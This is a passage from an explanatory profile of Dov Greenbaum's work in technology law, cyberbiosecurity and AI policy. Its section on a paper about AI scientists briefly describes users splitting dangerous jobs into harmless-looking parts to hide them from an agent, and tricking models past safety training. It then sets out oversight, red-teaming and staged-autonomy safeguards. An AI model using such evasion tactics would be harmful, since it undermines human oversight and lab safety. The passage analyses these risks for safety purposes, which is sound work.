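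Policy work is harder to trace. None of the 26 project summaries mentions a finished amicus brief or a bill for Israel's parliament. The closest is a proposal on space debris from the class of 2020. According to the Zvi Meitar Institute's booklet, three undergraduates judged the existing treaties inadequate and drafted three additional articles. These would define space debris, make satellites expire after 25 years, and require every spacefaring nation to help pay for cleanup. The students hoped their text would become binding international law.

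The institute may have lowered its own expectations. The Zvi Meitar Institute's 2022–23 booklet still listed amicus briefs and draft statutes among the things students would have the chance to write. The 2024–25 booklet lists position papers and blogs instead, although briefs and statutes remain an option for the research project. Advice to ministries and companies often stays private, so the institute may have done more than it has published. But there is much better evidence that it trains students and informs the public than that it has changed any law.

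### What is cyberbiosecurity?

Greenbaum's largest scholarly work from his time at the institute is *Cyberbiosecurity* (2023), a 300-page book of 15 chapters that he edited. Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data, laboratories and DNA synthesis from computer-based threats. The contributors come from universities, industry and government, and their topics include medical data security, how to score the seriousness of a weakness, and the legal implications. According to the bookseller Wisepress, Greenbaum wrote an introduction. Randall Murch wrote the opening chapter, on the field's origins.

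The policy problem arises because biologists now store genomes in shared databases, collaborate online and run laboratory equipment from computers. A hacker can therefore expose patients' data, as in a hospital, but can also corrupt research results or interfere with drug production. Biosafety rules developed around physical hazards such as germs and toxins, while computer security specialists seldom know much biology. Biosafety and computer security specialists can each easily assume that the other group is handling the risks where their fields overlap.

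*Cyberbiosecurity: An Emerging New Discipline to Help Safeguard the Bioeconomy*, an early paper that proposed the field, argued that meetings and articles had pointed out many vulnerabilities without providing a systematic way to rank them, train people or set standards. Greenbaum's book partly responds to that gap by bringing the different specialists together in one volume. Governments also have an interest in the field. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats cyberbiosecurity as practices against digital threats to biosafety and biosecurity, and connects it with a UN call for states to prevent the weaponisation of new technologies.

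Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, critically examined the field's claims about threats to biological data. The threat was real, since cyber attacks on vaccine companies and researchers surged during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is hard to decide how far to restrict data because of attacks that haven't happened yet. Greenbaum's early work is a reason to be careful. In 2003 he argued that owners' locks and licences were keeping scientists from data they needed, and security rules could do the same with a better justification. His 2011 proposal for a government-supported cloud, where researchers analyse data without downloading them, would ease the conflict, although a central store would also be a more attractive target.

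### The institute in 2025 and 2026

AI has dominated the institute's recent conferences, if not its student projects. According to *Shaping AI's Future*, an article in the university's magazine, the institute held two conferences in December 2024, one with the Tel Aviv district of the Israel Bar Association and the other with a group that included the AI policy centre at Israel's innovation ministry. Reichman University's *Responsible AI* (2025) describes the conference with the ministry, subtitled "Regulation Supporting Innovation". Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, opened it, and the speakers included officials from the justice, health and education ministries, a member of parliament, and executives from Microsoft Israel and the insurer Lemonade.

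Reichman University's *Law, Innovation, and AI* (2025) covers the conference for lawyers, at which Greenbaum interviewed Adam Snukal, a technology lawyer, about AI in finance, patents and health care. Google and Meta sent policy staff, and a deputy attorney general took part. Both conferences ended with calls for balanced or flexible regulation, which is unsurprising at events where regulators appear alongside companies they may regulate. The institute can bring these groups together, but the guest lists don't show whether it influences what they do afterwards.

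The Zvi Meitar Institute held another AI conference, titled "AI Regulation, Ethics and Society" in English, on 20 November 2025. It announced the conference in *AI Regulation, Ethics and Society* (2025) with the question "can we govern intelligence we don't yet fully understand?" This time the institute wrote more about the dangers, including unjust algorithms and laws that lag behind the technology, and invited civil society as well as industry.

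The university lists 13 publications from 2025 under Greenbaum's name, including chapters on the ethics of terraforming Mars and on magnetic brain stimulation outside the clinic, four pieces in *Science* and several articles on AI. In February 2026 he was in New Delhi with the Israeli delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. In Lokmat Times' *I imagine great things* (2026), an agency report from the summit, he said it was important for the Global South to join the discussion of AI. He also said that new technologies usually create more jobs than they destroy, but that people who don't learn to use AI may be left behind.

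The institute also continues to run its student programme. It scheduled a closing event for June 2026 and a retreat for the incoming class that October, and set a 17 May 2027 deadline for the next round of applications.

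## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

Greenbaum came to AI through medicine and neuroscience, years before chatbots made it a popular subject. His first articles on AI were mostly short commentaries in bioethics journals, about machines used in decisions about people's bodies and brains.

One of them, from 2015, was about predictive brain-machine interfaces. A brain-machine interface uses signals from the brain to control a device, such as an artificial limb, and a predictive one also guesses what its user is about to do. Judging by its title in Exaly's list, the commentary dealt with the duty of care, negligence and criminal responsibility. The law on these generally assumes that a person chose to do something or failed to take care. If a device acts on a guess before its user has decided anything, it's hard to say whose choice it was.

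About six months after Zvi Meitar's death, Greenbaum spoke about the same problem at a conference in Meitar's memory. A week before he died, Meitar had sent him the book *Rise of the Robots*, which raises the question of who is to blame when a robot hurts someone. *Robots will replace every serviceman*, a report of the lecture on the Israeli science site Hayadan, describes one of Greenbaum's examples, an AI brain chip triggered by the user's subconscious. If it causes harm, is the user or the chip guilty? He pointed out that people are already responsible, to different degrees, for their pets, children and employees, and asked which of these an AI system most resembles. The choice matters because employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work, while parents often aren't liable for their children's.

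He also mentioned Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which uses AI. People have to stay in the loop, he said, because otherwise nobody is responsible, but they also introduce mistakes. He ended by asking whether AI is a tool or a new kind of creature with obligations of its own, and left the question open. Greenbaum (2019) returned to the question in a column, *Can a Golem Have a Birthday and Other Questions of Legal Personhood*, through the Golem of Prague, the artificial man of Jewish legend. This time he asked whether an AI could be a legal person, as a corporation is, and according to the column's summary, that is for the courts to decide.

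In 2018 Greenbaum considered what would happen to the supply of donor organs if self-driving cars made fatal crashes rare. A year later he asked whether using AI to match organs with patients would be better or "just more of the same". His doubt is reasonable because software that learns from past decisions tends to repeat them, including the unfair ones.

The longest of these articles, from 2020, connects deepfakes (realistic fake recordings generated by AI) with research on how easily memories change. It warns that deepfakes could plant false memories that support fake news. If so, they would be harder to counter than an ordinary lie, since a viewer who learns that a video was fake may still remember the event it showed. Greenbaum also sees legitimate uses for deepfakes, and outlined them along with the dangers in a CTech column on the day of Israel's September 2019 election.

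### Teaching IBM's Watson to read copyright cases

In 2017 Greenbaum began writing about AI in his own profession. *Danger, Will Robinson* (Ben-Ari, Frish, Lazovski et al., 2017) describes an experiment with IBM's Watson, then the best-known AI system for answering questions. Greenbaum is the last of the paper's five authors, and the other four were current or former students with ties to the institute's programme.

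They wanted Watson to analyse court decisions on fair use, the American doctrine that lets people copy some copyrighted material without permission. They thought it would be fairly easy for Watson to identify who had won, but they also wanted it to work out why, which they considered far harder.

Fair use suited the experiment because it is federal law, so the team didn't need a separate scheme for every state, and because judges apply the same four factors each time:

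- the purpose of the use
- the nature of the original work
- the amount taken
- the effect on the market for the original

The team limited the project to publishing. They began with the federal circuits that include New York and California, where most such cases arise, but found too few decisions and had to include the other circuits.

They then went through the decisions sentence by sentence, tagging each relevant sentence with the factor it dealt with and the side it favoured. A sentence finding that the defendant had copied most of a book, for example, would get the tags "amount" and "plaintiff". Other tags marked the judge's reasoning and passages that didn't relate to any factor. After talking to IBM's engineers, the team estimated that Watson would need about 500 tagged decisions, or at least 10,000 relevant sentences at 20 to 25 per decision. Watson was then supposed to suggest the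 best arguments for either side of a hypothetical case.

The authors call this a proof of concept, but they report no results, including how often Watson got a case right. They describe the tagging as done and Watson's search for patterns as under way, but they conclude that the planning phase is complete and the next step is to implement the technology. Even a high accuracy rate would have needed careful interpretation, because judges write their opinions after deciding and choose the facts that support the result. A system trained on those opinions might learn how judges justify a decision without being able to predict one from the facts.

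In the article, Ben-Ari and colleagues expected algorithms to handle most commercial disputes and criminal sentencing, with human judges for appeals and new issues. They also expected that all but the most skilled litigators and corporate lawyers would lose their jobs, and that law schools would have to teach statistics and data analysis. They cited a 2015 survey of law firms in which 35% of respondents could see Watson replacing first-year lawyers. Only 20% thought computers would never replace human practitioners, down from 46% in 2011.

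AI has since overtaken the experiment. *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, presents a paper whose author drafted most of it in about an hour on 5 December 2022 by prompting ChatGPT, then less than a week old. No one had to tag 10,000 sentences first. Current models can sort the reasoning in a fair-use decision by factor and explain why one side won, and they can do the same for other areas of law.

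The forecast about law schools is also coming true at the University of Richmond, whose law journal published the article. According to Richmond Law Magazine's *Law's Newest Laboratory*, the school taught its first course focused on AI in spring 2024. One of the course's two teachers predicts that lawyers who use AI will replace lawyers who don't, a much milder forecast than the 2017 one.

### What did he argue in his columns?

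Greenbaum wrote for CTech nearly every week in 2019, on subjects ranging from e-scooters to shark documentaries, but only occasionally about AI. Four later columns each address a legal question about AI.

In *AI Ethics*, Greenbaum (2021) compared two answers to the question of who should make sure that AI is ethical, which had appeared within weeks of each other. New Chinese guidelines required developers to let humans override an AI system or shut it down. The World Economic Forum wanted companies to appoint a chief AI ethics officer and train their staff. Greenbaum doubted that people outside China would trust the guidelines. He also doubted that ethics teams could do much when ethics conflicted with a company's other goals, and gave Google's firing of two prominent ethics researchers as an example.

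He was more optimistic about teaching ethics to machines. An experimental system called Delphi seemed to be 92% accurate at moral reasoning, compared with around 50% for OpenAI's GPT-3, though models have changed so much since then that both figures are now only of historical interest. He never says who should do the policing. He supports education as the remedy, including a short programme his institute developed with Microsoft. But education doesn't address his own objection, because a company that ignores its ethics team for commercial reasons isn't acting out of ignorance.

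A month later he turned to what employers should have to do before using software to screen job applicants. Greenbaum (2021), in *When AI goes too far*, discussed a bill that New York's city council had passed by 38 votes to 4. It required an audit for bias before an employer could use such software, and notice to the applicants. The title suggests that he thought some limit was needed, and the year before, a team of his students had recommended a regulator for similar systems. When he wrote, the mayor was about to leave office and hadn't signed the bill, but it became law anyway. In December, McCarty Carino (2021) reported in *New NYC law restricts hiring based on artificial intelligence* that it was due to take effect at the start of 2023, and that Illinois and Maryland already had laws on AI in hiring.

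His column on ChatGPT appeared on 8 December 2022, just eight days after OpenAI released the chatbot. CTech summarized it as a warning that somebody must consider the legal consequences, and the headline compares the chatbot to Pandora's box. The column focused more on identifying a problem than on solving it.

The January 2023 CTech column *Microsoft's new voice mimicking AI VALL-E presents both opportunities and risks* has the most developed legal argument. Microsoft had announced VALL-E, an AI system that can imitate anyone's voice from a three-second recording, and had withheld the code. Greenbaum asked whether such an imitation infringes the right of publicity, which gives people some control over the commercial use of their name, image and voice.

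American courts had already ruled on human imitators. Bette Midler won a case in 1988 over a commercial that used a singer who sounded like her. Tom Waits won more than $2.5 million from the snack company Frito-Lay in 1992 for the same kind of imitation. Israel's Supreme Court recognised a right of publicity in 2004, and a 2016 ruling about Salvador Dalí's name extended it beyond death. Comedians on *Saturday Night Live* and its Israeli counterpart, *Eretz Nehederet*, also imitate famous people for a living, but nobody seems to sue them.

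Greenbaum reconciles these by drawing on copyright law, which protects parody more than satire. A parody uses a work to comment on that work, and its author is unlikely to get permission. A satire uses the work to comment on something else, so its author could have used different material. By analogy, an AI imitation should be lawful if it comments on the person whose voice it copies, just as a comedian's would be. It could infringe if its purpose is unrelated to that person and "any other voice would have been equally useful".

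The first half of this test works better than the second. Frito-Lay wanted a voice like Waits's because it was distinctive, so another voice would not have been equally useful, but the company still lost. Its use of the voice to sell snacks, without commenting on Waits, counted against it.

A later court ruling supports his decision to treat voices as a matter of publicity rights. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, describes a lawsuit by voice actors against the AI company Lovo. The court dismissed their copyright claims over the cloned voices because copyright protects a particular recording, not the qualities of a voice. It let their claims under New York's publicity law continue.

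The voice column is the latest one by Greenbaum that CTech lists.

### What could go wrong with an AI scientist?

An AI scientist is an AI agent that uses tools, sometimes including laboratory equipment, to plan and carry out scientific research. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines how such agents could cause harm and what to do about it. It is a perspective article in *Nature Communications*, so it presents an argument rather than an experiment. Greenbaum is the twelfth of its 14 authors, and Gerstein is the last.

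The main ideas should not be credited to Greenbaum. The classes of risk, the three-part scheme and the case for putting safeguards first all appear in an earlier version, Tang, Jin and colleagues' *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), and he is not one of its 13 authors. One difference is that the 2024 introduction proposes training and licences for users, while the 2025 introduction also includes developers. As a lawyer, Greenbaum might well have suggested that addition, but a reviewer could also have done so.

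The team classifies risks by the user's intent, the field of science and what is harmed. A malicious user may ask for something dangerous openly, or split the job into harmless-looking parts to hide the overall task from the agent. In other cases, the user has a legitimate goal but the agent does something dangerous while carrying it out. The scientific fields cover chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot arm injuring someone) and informational risks, plus those from emerging technologies. The harm can be to the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. A single accident can be classified in all three ways. If an agent working on a harmless compound releases a toxic gas, for example, the harm is unintended, the field is chemistry and the danger is to the health of the people in the laboratory.

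Tang and colleagues then trace the risks to the parts of an agent. The language model at its core can state falsehoods, and users can trick it into ignoring its safety training. The planning part may not predict the result of a long series of steps, or may keep retrying a method that can't work. When the agent acts, it may choose the wrong tool or send a wrong command to a robot. It may also lack safety knowledge that any specialist would have, or misread what is happening around it.

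Part of this list is already out of date. The team wrote that language models often struggle with deep reasoning, but by August 2026 King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, had credited AI with superhuman powers in specific parts of science, including formally verified deduction. The team's concerns still apply, because better reasoning would prevent some accidents but also make an agent more useful to a malicious user and harder for people to monitor.

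### Why put safeguards before autonomy?

Tang and colleagues argue that AI scientists need safeguards because they carry out actions rather than only produce text. A developer can make a chatbot safer by filtering its answers, but an AI scientist performs a sequence of actions. An action that is harmless on its own or in one setting may be dangerous when combined with others or in a different setting. Tang and colleagues compare this to a computer program that looks correct but fails when it runs. An agent can follow every step of a chemical procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist might have anticipated.

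They therefore want the field to move from output safety to behavioural safety, which means judging an agent's actions and decisions as well as its answers. Existing tests didn't do this. SciMT-Safety, a benchmark for scientific AI, measured whether a model refused malicious requests, but not whether it caused accidents during legitimate work. Since errors in a laboratory can spread and cause physical harm, the team concludes that developers should prioritise risk control over making agents more autonomous.

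Their scheme has three parts, for humans, agents and the environment. Under the rules for humans, which are modelled on driving, users would need training and a licence, and developers would need certification, as carmakers do. Committees like those that review medical research would oversee projects. Outside auditors would mostly see anonymised patterns of use, so that laboratories could protect their unpublished work. Only serious incidents would need a detailed external review.

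The second part is to train agents to work as careful experts do. Data for this training is scarce because scientists publish their results but seldom record the order in which they did things, which tools they used or why they changed their approach. The team suggests observing experts, logging their work and having them judge whole sequences of actions. It also wants specialists to red-team the agents, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

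The third part concerns what agents do in the world and what they learn from it. An agent could rehearse an experiment in a simulated laboratory before using real equipment. A second model could check its plans, and a committee of experts could approve the use of dangerous tools. Developers can also restrict what an agent can do, for example by letting it read files but not write them.

An agent would then start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and get more autonomy as it met safety targets. The team accepts that checks slow an agent down and that international enforcement would be difficult.

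Licensing looks like the weakest proposal. It would help with careless users, but a malicious one could use an unlicensed agent, and the article offers no good solution to that. Restricting tools and dangerous materials is more promising because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty. The article also sometimes describes its proposals as if they were a working system. For example, it mentions initial tests of its red-teaming criteria on agents for chemical synthesis but gives no figures from them.

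King's survey is much more enthusiastic. He led the project behind Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran its own experiments. He calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, and thinks AI is the only feasible way to make science as productive as the world needs. He still warns that AI scientists could concentrate power, automate error and connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. He proposes matching oversight to risk and giving systems more autonomy as they prove reliable.

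In practice that is close to the staged autonomy in the 2025 article. The two disagree more about how much an AI scientist needs to know. King argues that science suits AI because its problems are narrow and nature doesn't try to deceive anyone, so a system mainly has to understand the immediate scientific context. Tang and colleagues argue that the danger often lies outside that context, in the state of the laboratory or the purpose of the person giving instructions. King's point is a good reason to expect AI scientists to make discoveries, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because users may try to deceive the system even if nature doesn't.

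### Book reviews in *Science*

Greenbaum has also reviewed books on technology for *Science*, including one in 2017 about people who hope to defeat death by merging with machines and a biography of the mathematician John von Neumann in 2022. The Gerstein Lab lists three recent pieces in the journal that he wrote with Gerstein: "Hidden human costs of AI" and "Uncertainty abounds, what now?" from 2025, and "The scope of biological possibility expands" from 2026.

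The first and third titles, one expressing worry about AI and the other excitement about biology, are weak evidence of his opinions, because a review's title usually describes the book and an editor often chooses it. His remarks about AI and jobs at the New Delhi summit were more optimistic than the 2025 title.
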